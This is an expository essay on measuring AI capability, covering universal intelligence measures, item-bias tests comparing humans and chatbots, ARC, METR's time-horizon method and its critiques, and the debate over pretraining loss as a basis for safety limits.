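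The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which almost nobody would predict. Simple environments count most, so an agent gets a high score only if it tends to look for simple patterns first.

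A specialised system scores poorly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a high reward in chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learning program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. They are less sure how people would score, because much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, so a person might not score far above some learning algorithms.

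*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason to give simple environments the most weight. If the environments that matter to us are not especially simple, a measure weighted this way may rank systems in the wrong order for our purposes.

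### Why the universal measure doesn't settle the matter

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that they have offered a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which must contain no regularity at all. Statisticians can't check for every possible regularity, but they can check for many. Similarly, an evaluator could generate environments at random, run the agent in each and take a weighted average of the rewards. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a prototype of this kind and uses it to evaluate several artificial agents.

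A more serious objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language corresponds to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But each bit of difference changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 10-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

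Systems A and B illustrate this. Suppose arithmetic and navigation are the only two environments, and the rewards are the scores above divided by 100. On one machine, arithmetic takes 5 bits to describe and navigation takes 7. On another, arithmetic takes 7 and navigation takes 5.

| Program lengths | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 5 bits, navigation 7 bits | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Arithmetic 7 bits, navigation 5 bits | 0.020 | 0.029 |

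The evaluator no longer chooses the weights directly, but the choice of machine has the same effect.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of weights can change an agent's score. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They construct an environment that gives no reward if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI and full reward if it starts with any other. If the weights give this environment, say, 99% of the total, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as we like to the maximum.

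The usual reply is that such machines are unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents that can cope with many environments. Leike and Hutter agree that their own constructions should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to give each machine a probability based on how easily other machines could simulate it, but no stable distribution of this kind exists. An evaluator could instead accept only machines with a short translator to some trusted machine, but would then have to choose the trusted machine.

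Another response is to improve the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI copes better with bad starting assumptions if it explores more. But this doesn't fix the measure, because the first action in Leike and Hutter's environment determines the outcome, and an agent that starts with the wrong one can't recover by exploring later.

### Questions that are harder for one group

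A single scale also requires tasks to have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Most people easily solve the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. One ability score per test-taker cannot fit both results, because people would need a higher score than these models to explain the puzzle results and a lower one to explain the science results.

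Psychologists have a test for this, which they use to find exam questions that are unfair to a group of people. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a wordy mathematics question may be harder for pupils who are still learning the language than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics.

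Suppose that 100 people and 100 chatbots all answered 30 of the other 39 questions on a test correctly. If 80 of the people and 50 of the chatbots pass the remaining item, a difference in overall ability can't easily explain the gap. The odds of passing are 4 to 1 for the people and 1 to 1 for the chatbots, which gives an odds ratio of 4. The Mantel-Haenszel test makes this comparison within several bands of ability and combines the results. An alternative is to fit a logistic regression to all the test-takers at once:

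log-odds of passing = β₀ + β₁ × rest score + β₂ × group + β₃ × rest score × group

The rest score is the number of other items that a test-taker passed, and group is coded as 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If only β₂ differs from zero, the item favours one group by the same amount at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from zero, the size of the advantage depends on ability.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used both methods to compare human test-takers with six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a school chemistry test and the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. The logistic method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance exam items. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 entrance exam items.

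The students and the chatbots had similar overall scores in chemistry, but they found different questions hard:

| Chemistry item | Students who passed | Chatbot runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |

The chatbots' 120 sets of answers came from only six models, each run 20 times, so they provide much less evidence than answers from 120 different test-takers would. The paper's lists for the two methods also conflict on which group each item favours, apparently because of a labelling error, and only the logistic list matches the raw scores. Despite these weaknesses, gaps as large as those in the table are hard to dismiss. They suggest that trying out new exam questions on language models first, an idea that *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses* (2025) examines, could mislead test developers. Judging by the chatbots'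 answers, item 17 would have seemed one of the easiest in the test, but it was one of the hardest for students.

Translation can also change which questions are hard. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' results on the same questions in English and other languages. On school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the items became significantly easier or harder relative to the rest of the test. On MMLU exam questions, the average was 32%, with a high of 69% in Swahili. For a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly, the shift in difficulty on these items changed that chance by about 38 percentage points.

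Differences between AI developers may be smaller. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 81 models responded to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark on which a model generally passes by refusing a harmful request. Refusal is a propensity, not a capability, but the statistical question is the same. When the researchers matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on their overall tendency to refuse, the two groups differed on 13 prompts by the Mantel-Haenszel test and 17 by a logistic test.

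These numbers fell to 1 and 2 when Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text probably depends mostly on whether it has memorised that text, so the single score had mixed two different things. Some of the apparent differences between developers may have come from this mixture. However, the separate scores could also hide real differences, because the researchers calculated them from the same items they were testing.

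Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models with open ones. The closed models averaged 78% and the open ones 51%, but neither method flagged any items. One group can therefore score much higher than another without any sign that the order of item difficulty differs between them.

A clean result on a DIF test can be misleading, because the test matches people and machines on the rest of their answers and so can't detect a problem that affects every question equally. For example, if an exam uses tiny print, long-sighted pupils without glasses may do worse on all of it, and they will look less able.

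### When the test causes the failure

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should look for performance limits that hide a machine's abilities as carefully as they do in infants and animals. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists therefore showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, which suggests they expected them to fall.

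A fairer test can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. To test this, researchers placed a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human home, where people raised him and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying capacity for language.

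Firestone recommends giving machines some of people's limits, giving people some of machines' limits, and adapting the task to each when the limits can't be made equal. For example, people see sharply only at the centre of their vision, while an image-recognition program may receive a picture that is sharp all over. The program, however, may be limited to a fixed list of labels. If it labels a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" and a person calls the same pattern noise, the program's answer seems absurd, but "noise" may not have been on its list. A fairer comparison would make the person choose from the same list.

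Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the argument to language models. They describe two forms of human-centred bias. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They give several other possible causes:

- The test may demand an extra skill. Hu and Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences than when they asked which sentence was better. Judging grammar in words is a separate skill from using it correctly.
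- The model may not have done enough computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In a test sentence about putting glow sticks into jars, it had to work out which of the two was too big. It preferred the wrong answer after a few repetitions and the right one after more.
- Another process may interfere. Small networks trained on a type of addition can develop a general method that works, while answers they memorised earlier still cause errors on new sums.

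Unequal conditions can reverse the result of a comparison. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The other form of bias is to dismiss a success because the machine didn't reach it the way a human would. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has learned a general method of addition that people don't use. They argue that this model can add, whereas a system that looks up memorised sums can't. An observer who sees only the answers can try to tell the two apart with sums too long or unusual for a system to have memorised. The AI judges that underrated the first reasoning models had a related problem, because they had learned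 what good work looked like from systems that worked differently.

Expectations about how a task must be done can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had thought that some visual reasoning tasks might require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, as in the brain. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) examined these tasks in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* and found that feedback might not be necessary.

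### Whether such allowances can excuse any failure

The worry is that someone defending a model can always excuse a failed test, first by saying that the wording was confusing and then, if the model fails with clearer wording, by saying that it needed more time. An evaluator would learn nothing from a claim of competence that no failure could count against.

A dispute over letter puzzles shows how the problem arises. In a typical puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the test-taker has to change MNO the same way. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on problems like this. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models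 do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet while doing so.

An evaluator can test this explanation. Suppose a model solves 80% of the ordinary puzzles and 30% of the shuffled ones. If counting is the obstacle, the model should also fail when the only task is to find the letter two places after O in the shuffled alphabet. If it gets that right 95% of the time, counting can't explain most of the drop. The evaluator could also give the model a tool that counts positions but doesn't work out the analogy, and see whether its score on the shuffled puzzles recovers. Firestone's account of Nim follows the same logic, since the researchers removed the suspected obstacle and the failure remained.

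Millière and Rathkopf propose a more direct criterion: a cause of failure is separate from the competence if it lies in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. They recommend looking inside the model to check whether it does. An evaluator with only black-box access has to rely on experiments like the ones above.

Evaluators should make the same allowances for people and machines. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this could happen in tests of grammar, if researchers expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but attribute people's mistakes to lapses of attention. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics have been sceptical of machines' results but have hardly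 examined how researchers select and score the human results. The simplest remedy is to give real people the same test and report their errors too.

How much allowance to make also depends on what the estimate is for. A scientist who wants to know whether a model can reason by analogy should give it a tool for counting, but a company that will use the model without that tool should include its counting errors in full.

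### Hernández-Orallo's tests

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed the C-Test, a test based on similar mathematics to Legg and Hutter's measure, before they published theirs. Legg and Hutter describe it as the only formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test by the time they wrote. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, each with a calculated complexity:

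| Sequence | Answer | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j, _ | m | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ | g | 12 |

The second sequence is more complex because it combines two patterns, one that goes back one letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and one that goes forward two (a, c, e, g).

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so the C-Test uses a version by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 (2^10) steps has a complexity of 30. A computer can calculate this version because it can abandon any program that has run for too long. The test uses only sequences whose simplest explanation is much simpler than any other, which makes the choice of reference machine less important. People who took the test got intuitively reasonable results.

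The difficulty of an item therefore comes from a formula, not from the results of any group of test-takers. That makes the C-Test fairer for comparing species and machines, but it doesn't ensure that complex sequences are harder for every system. The test also covers a narrow skill. Legg and Hutter point out that a machine with special routines for typical IQ questions could get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only observes a pattern and never has to act.

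Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe addressed this criticism in 2010 by proposing an interactive test. It would adjust the complexity of its environments and the time allowed according to how the test-taker performed, so that the same test could suit a slow animal or a fast program. The evaluator would still have to choose a reference machine and a way for each test-taker to see and act.

More recently, Hernández-Orallo helped develop ADeLe, which replaces the single number with a profile of demands and abilities. The profile avoids fixed weights for different abilities, but ADeLe's levels of difficulty depend on how many people could answer a question. These levels may be in the wrong order for a system that has difficulty with different things than people do, as the chatbots did in chemistry.

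### Chollet's proposal

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill are unfair in another way. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form,

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

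averaged over a range of tasks. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 100 practice games and the other after a million. If they started with the same knowledge, a test of skill would rate them equal, while Chollet's definition rates the first far higher.

Chollet designed ARC, the original version of ARC-AGI, to put this into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as what an object is, how to count and what symmetry looks like. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions should help little.

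The definition is hard to apply to existing systems because the evaluator needs to know how much knowledge and experience each one started with. A language model has read more text than any person could, its developer may not publish the details, and there is no obvious way to compare that text with a child's years of seeing and touching things. Chollet's full formula measures these quantities with the same kind of program lengths as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. The evaluator also has to choose the formula's range of tasks and the value of each, so the choice between arithmetic and navigation is still open.

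An ARC score records only how many puzzles a system solved, so it doesn't directly measure how efficiently the system learned. A developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which raises the score through experience rather than efficiency. Epoch AI's estimates of slope and difficulty imply that the strongest models should now solve nearly all of the original puzzles. That is good evidence of skill at such puzzles, but much weaker evidence of how efficiently the models learned it.

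Learning efficiency is also different from present capability. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may adapt faster but can do much less. Checking a bridge design this week requires present capability, so an engineer is the better choice however quickly the child learns.

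## Human working time and text prediction as common scales

A profile of abilities or a puzzle test doesn't show a layperson how far AI systems have come, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a system by how long a person would need for the jobs it can complete. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different scale, based on how accurately a language model predicts text. Either scale could cover models from different companies and years, so policymakers might use one to set safety limits.

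### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR measures it in four steps:

1. METR writes tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, such as implementing a function or training a classifier.
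2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, with the same instructions as the AI system. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times without help.
4. METR fits a curve of the system's success rate against the logarithm of task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

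The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. The constants α and β set the curve's position and steepness. The curve crosses 50% when log₂(t) equals α/β. Suppose the best fit for a system is α = 6 and β = 0.75. Then log₂(t) is 8, and the time horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or 4 hours and 16 minutes.

| Task length | 16 minutes | 1 h 4 min | 4 h 16 min | 17 h 4 min |
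|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 82% | 50% | 18% |

The time-horizon method is item response theory with the logarithm of human working time in place of an item's difficulty, so the horizon is an ability score expressed in minutes. Once people have been timed on the tasks, an evaluator can calculate it with only black-box access to the system and no reference models.

An AI system with a four-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take people four hours, so it cannot necessarily replace a person for that long. It may finish such a task in ten minutes, because METR ignores how long the system takes.

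Some users prefer an 80% horizon, which is about 71 minutes in the example. But this horizon can fall when a system gets better at long tasks, as METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out, because the same two constants determine the whole curve. Suppose such an improvement flattens the fitted curve to α = 4.25 and β = 0.5. The 50% horizon rises to about six hours, while the 80% horizon falls to 53 minutes, even if the system is as good at short tasks as before.

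### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best systems failed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only five of those 31 had lengths based on measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

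When a system passes nearly every task, only a handful of long tasks determine where its success curve crosses 50%, so its estimated time horizon is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from that winter, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The analyst's choices also matter more in such cases. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

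In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which makes it ten times longer each year. METR originally reported a doubling every seven months, which would make it only 3.3 times longer each year.

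Forecasts that extrapolated the older trend were too low. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A work week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of her range.

Measuring how long humans take also becomes expensive as tasks get longer. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, and 30 such tasks would take 4,800 hours. As systems improve, accurate task lengths will matter more, but evaluators will probably have to estimate more of them instead of measuring them.

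The tasks that people can time and programs can score also leave out a lot of work. Models are still weaker at the update's judgement tasks, such as designing AI evaluations, than at coding. Newsroom America describes the main open question as how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to other work. A horizon of one work week is therefore an estimate for well-specified technical tasks, and it may not apply to a week of management or scientific planning.

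### Where longer tasks are not harder

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a curve that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, and fitted its shape to the data. They used the same curve for all 26 systems.

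The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 20 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 3 minutes. In this range, a small gain in ability can greatly lengthen a system's horizon, because a system that passes half of the 3-minute tasks also passes nearly half of the 20-minute ones. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

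Nguyen and Fithian tested how well the new flexible curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. They split the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of prediction quality. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. The two methods gave nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems, so the correction changes estimates of past AI capabilities more than estimates of current ones.

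They also found that a system's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. If attempts were independent, the system would pass all or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Running a system ten times on one task therefore reveals much less about its capabilities than running it once on each of ten tasks.

METR's published horizons seem to be good measures of ability on this set of software tasks, even where they are poor measures of the human time at which a system succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian converted their ability scores into minutes with a simple rescaling, and the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly, more closely than their own corrected horizons did.

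Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, raises the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, whereas each rise of one degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. If so, nobody can tell from the chart whether capability itself is growing exponentially. Human time is growing exponentially, but its logarithm, which METR uses as its measure of difficulty, is growing linearly. Both descriptions give the same forecast of which tasks a system will soon be able to do.

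### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or on an expert's guess. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks without a usable measured time at 29%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked out how much errors in these lengths could change the results:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
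|---|---|
| Allow for random uncertainty in the human times | Intervals around the horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

The people who would have needed longest to finish a task are the most likely to give up. Leaving out failed attempts therefore makes the task look shorter than it is, which leads evaluators to underestimate a system that can do it.

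The factor of 2.3 is large enough to affect a decision. A reported horizon of 40 hours could be 17 hours for workers faster than the people METR timed, or 92 hours for slower ones. An employer with unusually quick engineers should therefore expect a shorter horizon than the reported one.

The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor cancels out. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every system's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. ErnestScribbler describes one error that would not cancel, but had no data to test for it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest. The newest systems' horizons would then be the most understated, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

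Future growth remains uncertain even when past growth is estimated reliably. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four statistical models fitted METR's results about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but made very different predictions about the future. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay steady beyond the present range of tasks. If difficulty again rose little with human time among tasks of several weeks, horizons would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability, and if it rose steeply, progress would seem to stall.

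### Time horizons for other work and other systems

Tests on real work have given much lower figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam's source derived the horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measuring them directly. The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of METR's two figures.

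Gaps this large are still hard to explain by statistics alone, and other evidence suggests the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Real work tends to be messier than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and a scoring program.

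A time horizon makes sense in another field only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the system. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. The data were noisy but together showed a similar upward trend. But Nguyen and Fithian note that for video understanding, METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

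Human working time can be a misleading measure of capability, as a calculator program shows. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications, well over an hour of work, and the program does it instantly. Its time horizon for arithmetic is practically unlimited, yet it can't complete a two-minute task of any other kind. A language model's time horizon is informative because the model's success rate falls steadily as METR's tasks take people longer. An evaluator has to check that the same holds for a new kind of system before reporting a time horizon for it.

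That check requires only the new system's own results. An evaluator can sort the tasks by human time and compare success rates for short and long ones. If the system passes 60% of the ten-minute tasks and 55% of the ten-hour tasks, the 50% point will lie far out on a nearly flat line, and a few more failures could move it by a factor of ten. In that case the evaluator should report the success rates and leave out the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different measure of difficulty, because human time may not be the best guide to what is hard for a robot.

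### What pretraining loss measures

Evaluators can measure pretraining loss without giving the model any tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The loss is the average error of the resulting "base model" on text it did not see in training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results.

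Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three tokens that actually come next. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is about 2.2. This corresponds to choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

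An outside observer with black-box access usually can't measure the loss, because this requires the probability of each token in a chosen text, and many commercial services return only the tokens the model generates. Developers also rarely sell access to the base model. They sell a version with further training, much of it by reinforcement learning, which changes the probabilities. For closed models, the scale therefore depends on developers publishing their own measurements, while anyone with enough computing power can measure an open-weight base model.

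### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of a modern AI system comes from one simple process, training a program to compress a very large body of text, and that the system's many techniques mostly harness that intelligence. Prediction and compression are equivalent. An ideal code uses one bit for a token with probability one half and two bits for a token with probability one quarter, so a text can be stored in less space when a model predicts it better. On this view, falling loss is the most direct sign of progress.

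Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common safety limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A limit on loss would keep working as developers learned to train more efficiently, whereas a limit on computing power would let through ever stronger models.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token grows by a factor of about 1.02 a year at the slower rate and about 1.17 at the faster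 rate.

The same data give a strong reason not to use loss alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, largely because of reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models, but an observer who tracked only the loss would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

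Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the recent acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and a change in how its models split text into tokens could have affected comparisons with the oldest models. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the pattern. Even if the acceleration is real, the loss does not show which tasks a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

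### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set limits. The most important for capability estimation is that loss does not measure anything a model learns through reinforcement learning.

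To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. Anthropic builds the index from internal and external benchmarks, using the same statistical method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
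|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

The table also supports Kaplan's more favourable remark about loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide only when models have had similar training after pretraining.

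Outsiders can't rerun the internal Anthropic benchmarks used in the AECI, so they have to take the scores on trust. METR has had closer access and used the index to measure Anthropic's rate of progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate and its warning that the cause is uncertain. Loss would be a useful check on such a finding because it doesn't depend on which benchmarks the developer chose.

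Kaplan also objects that, under a limit, developers could change the number through how they arrange training or format the test. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. Kaplan also thinks a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Anthropic instead wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

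### Why losses from different developers don't compare

Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code. Some code is much more predictable than other code, so a lower loss may mean only that the test code was easier to predict. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that the companies use different units and reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the curves.

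The unit of loss per token changes with how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of each model's token probabilities add up to 80 for the whole passage. If the first model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second splits it into 80, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, so the second looks worse even though it predicts the passage equally well.

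Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The test texts would still differ until developers agreed on a shared one and kept it out of all their training data. Until then, an evaluator can't tell which company has the better base model, but can compare an acceleration, such as OpenAI's sevenfold one, with the trend at another company, because a ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on the unit.

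### How fast capability rises at a fixed loss

Researchers can directly test how much of a model's capability its loss leaves out by using open-weight models, because they can measure all of them on the same text. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the loss of their base models on web pages, code and other text from after the models' training. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in tokens, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date.

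The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace would have continued with no improvement in loss. The result changed little with the kind of text Ivanov used, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve reflects only a growing emphasis on code.

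An evaluator can use this figure to judge how quickly a conversion from loss to capability goes out of date. If a given loss corresponded to an index score of 140 last year, a new model with the same loss should score about 147 this year. For Pachocki's proposal, the figure implies that a limit on loss would slow progress by at most about half.

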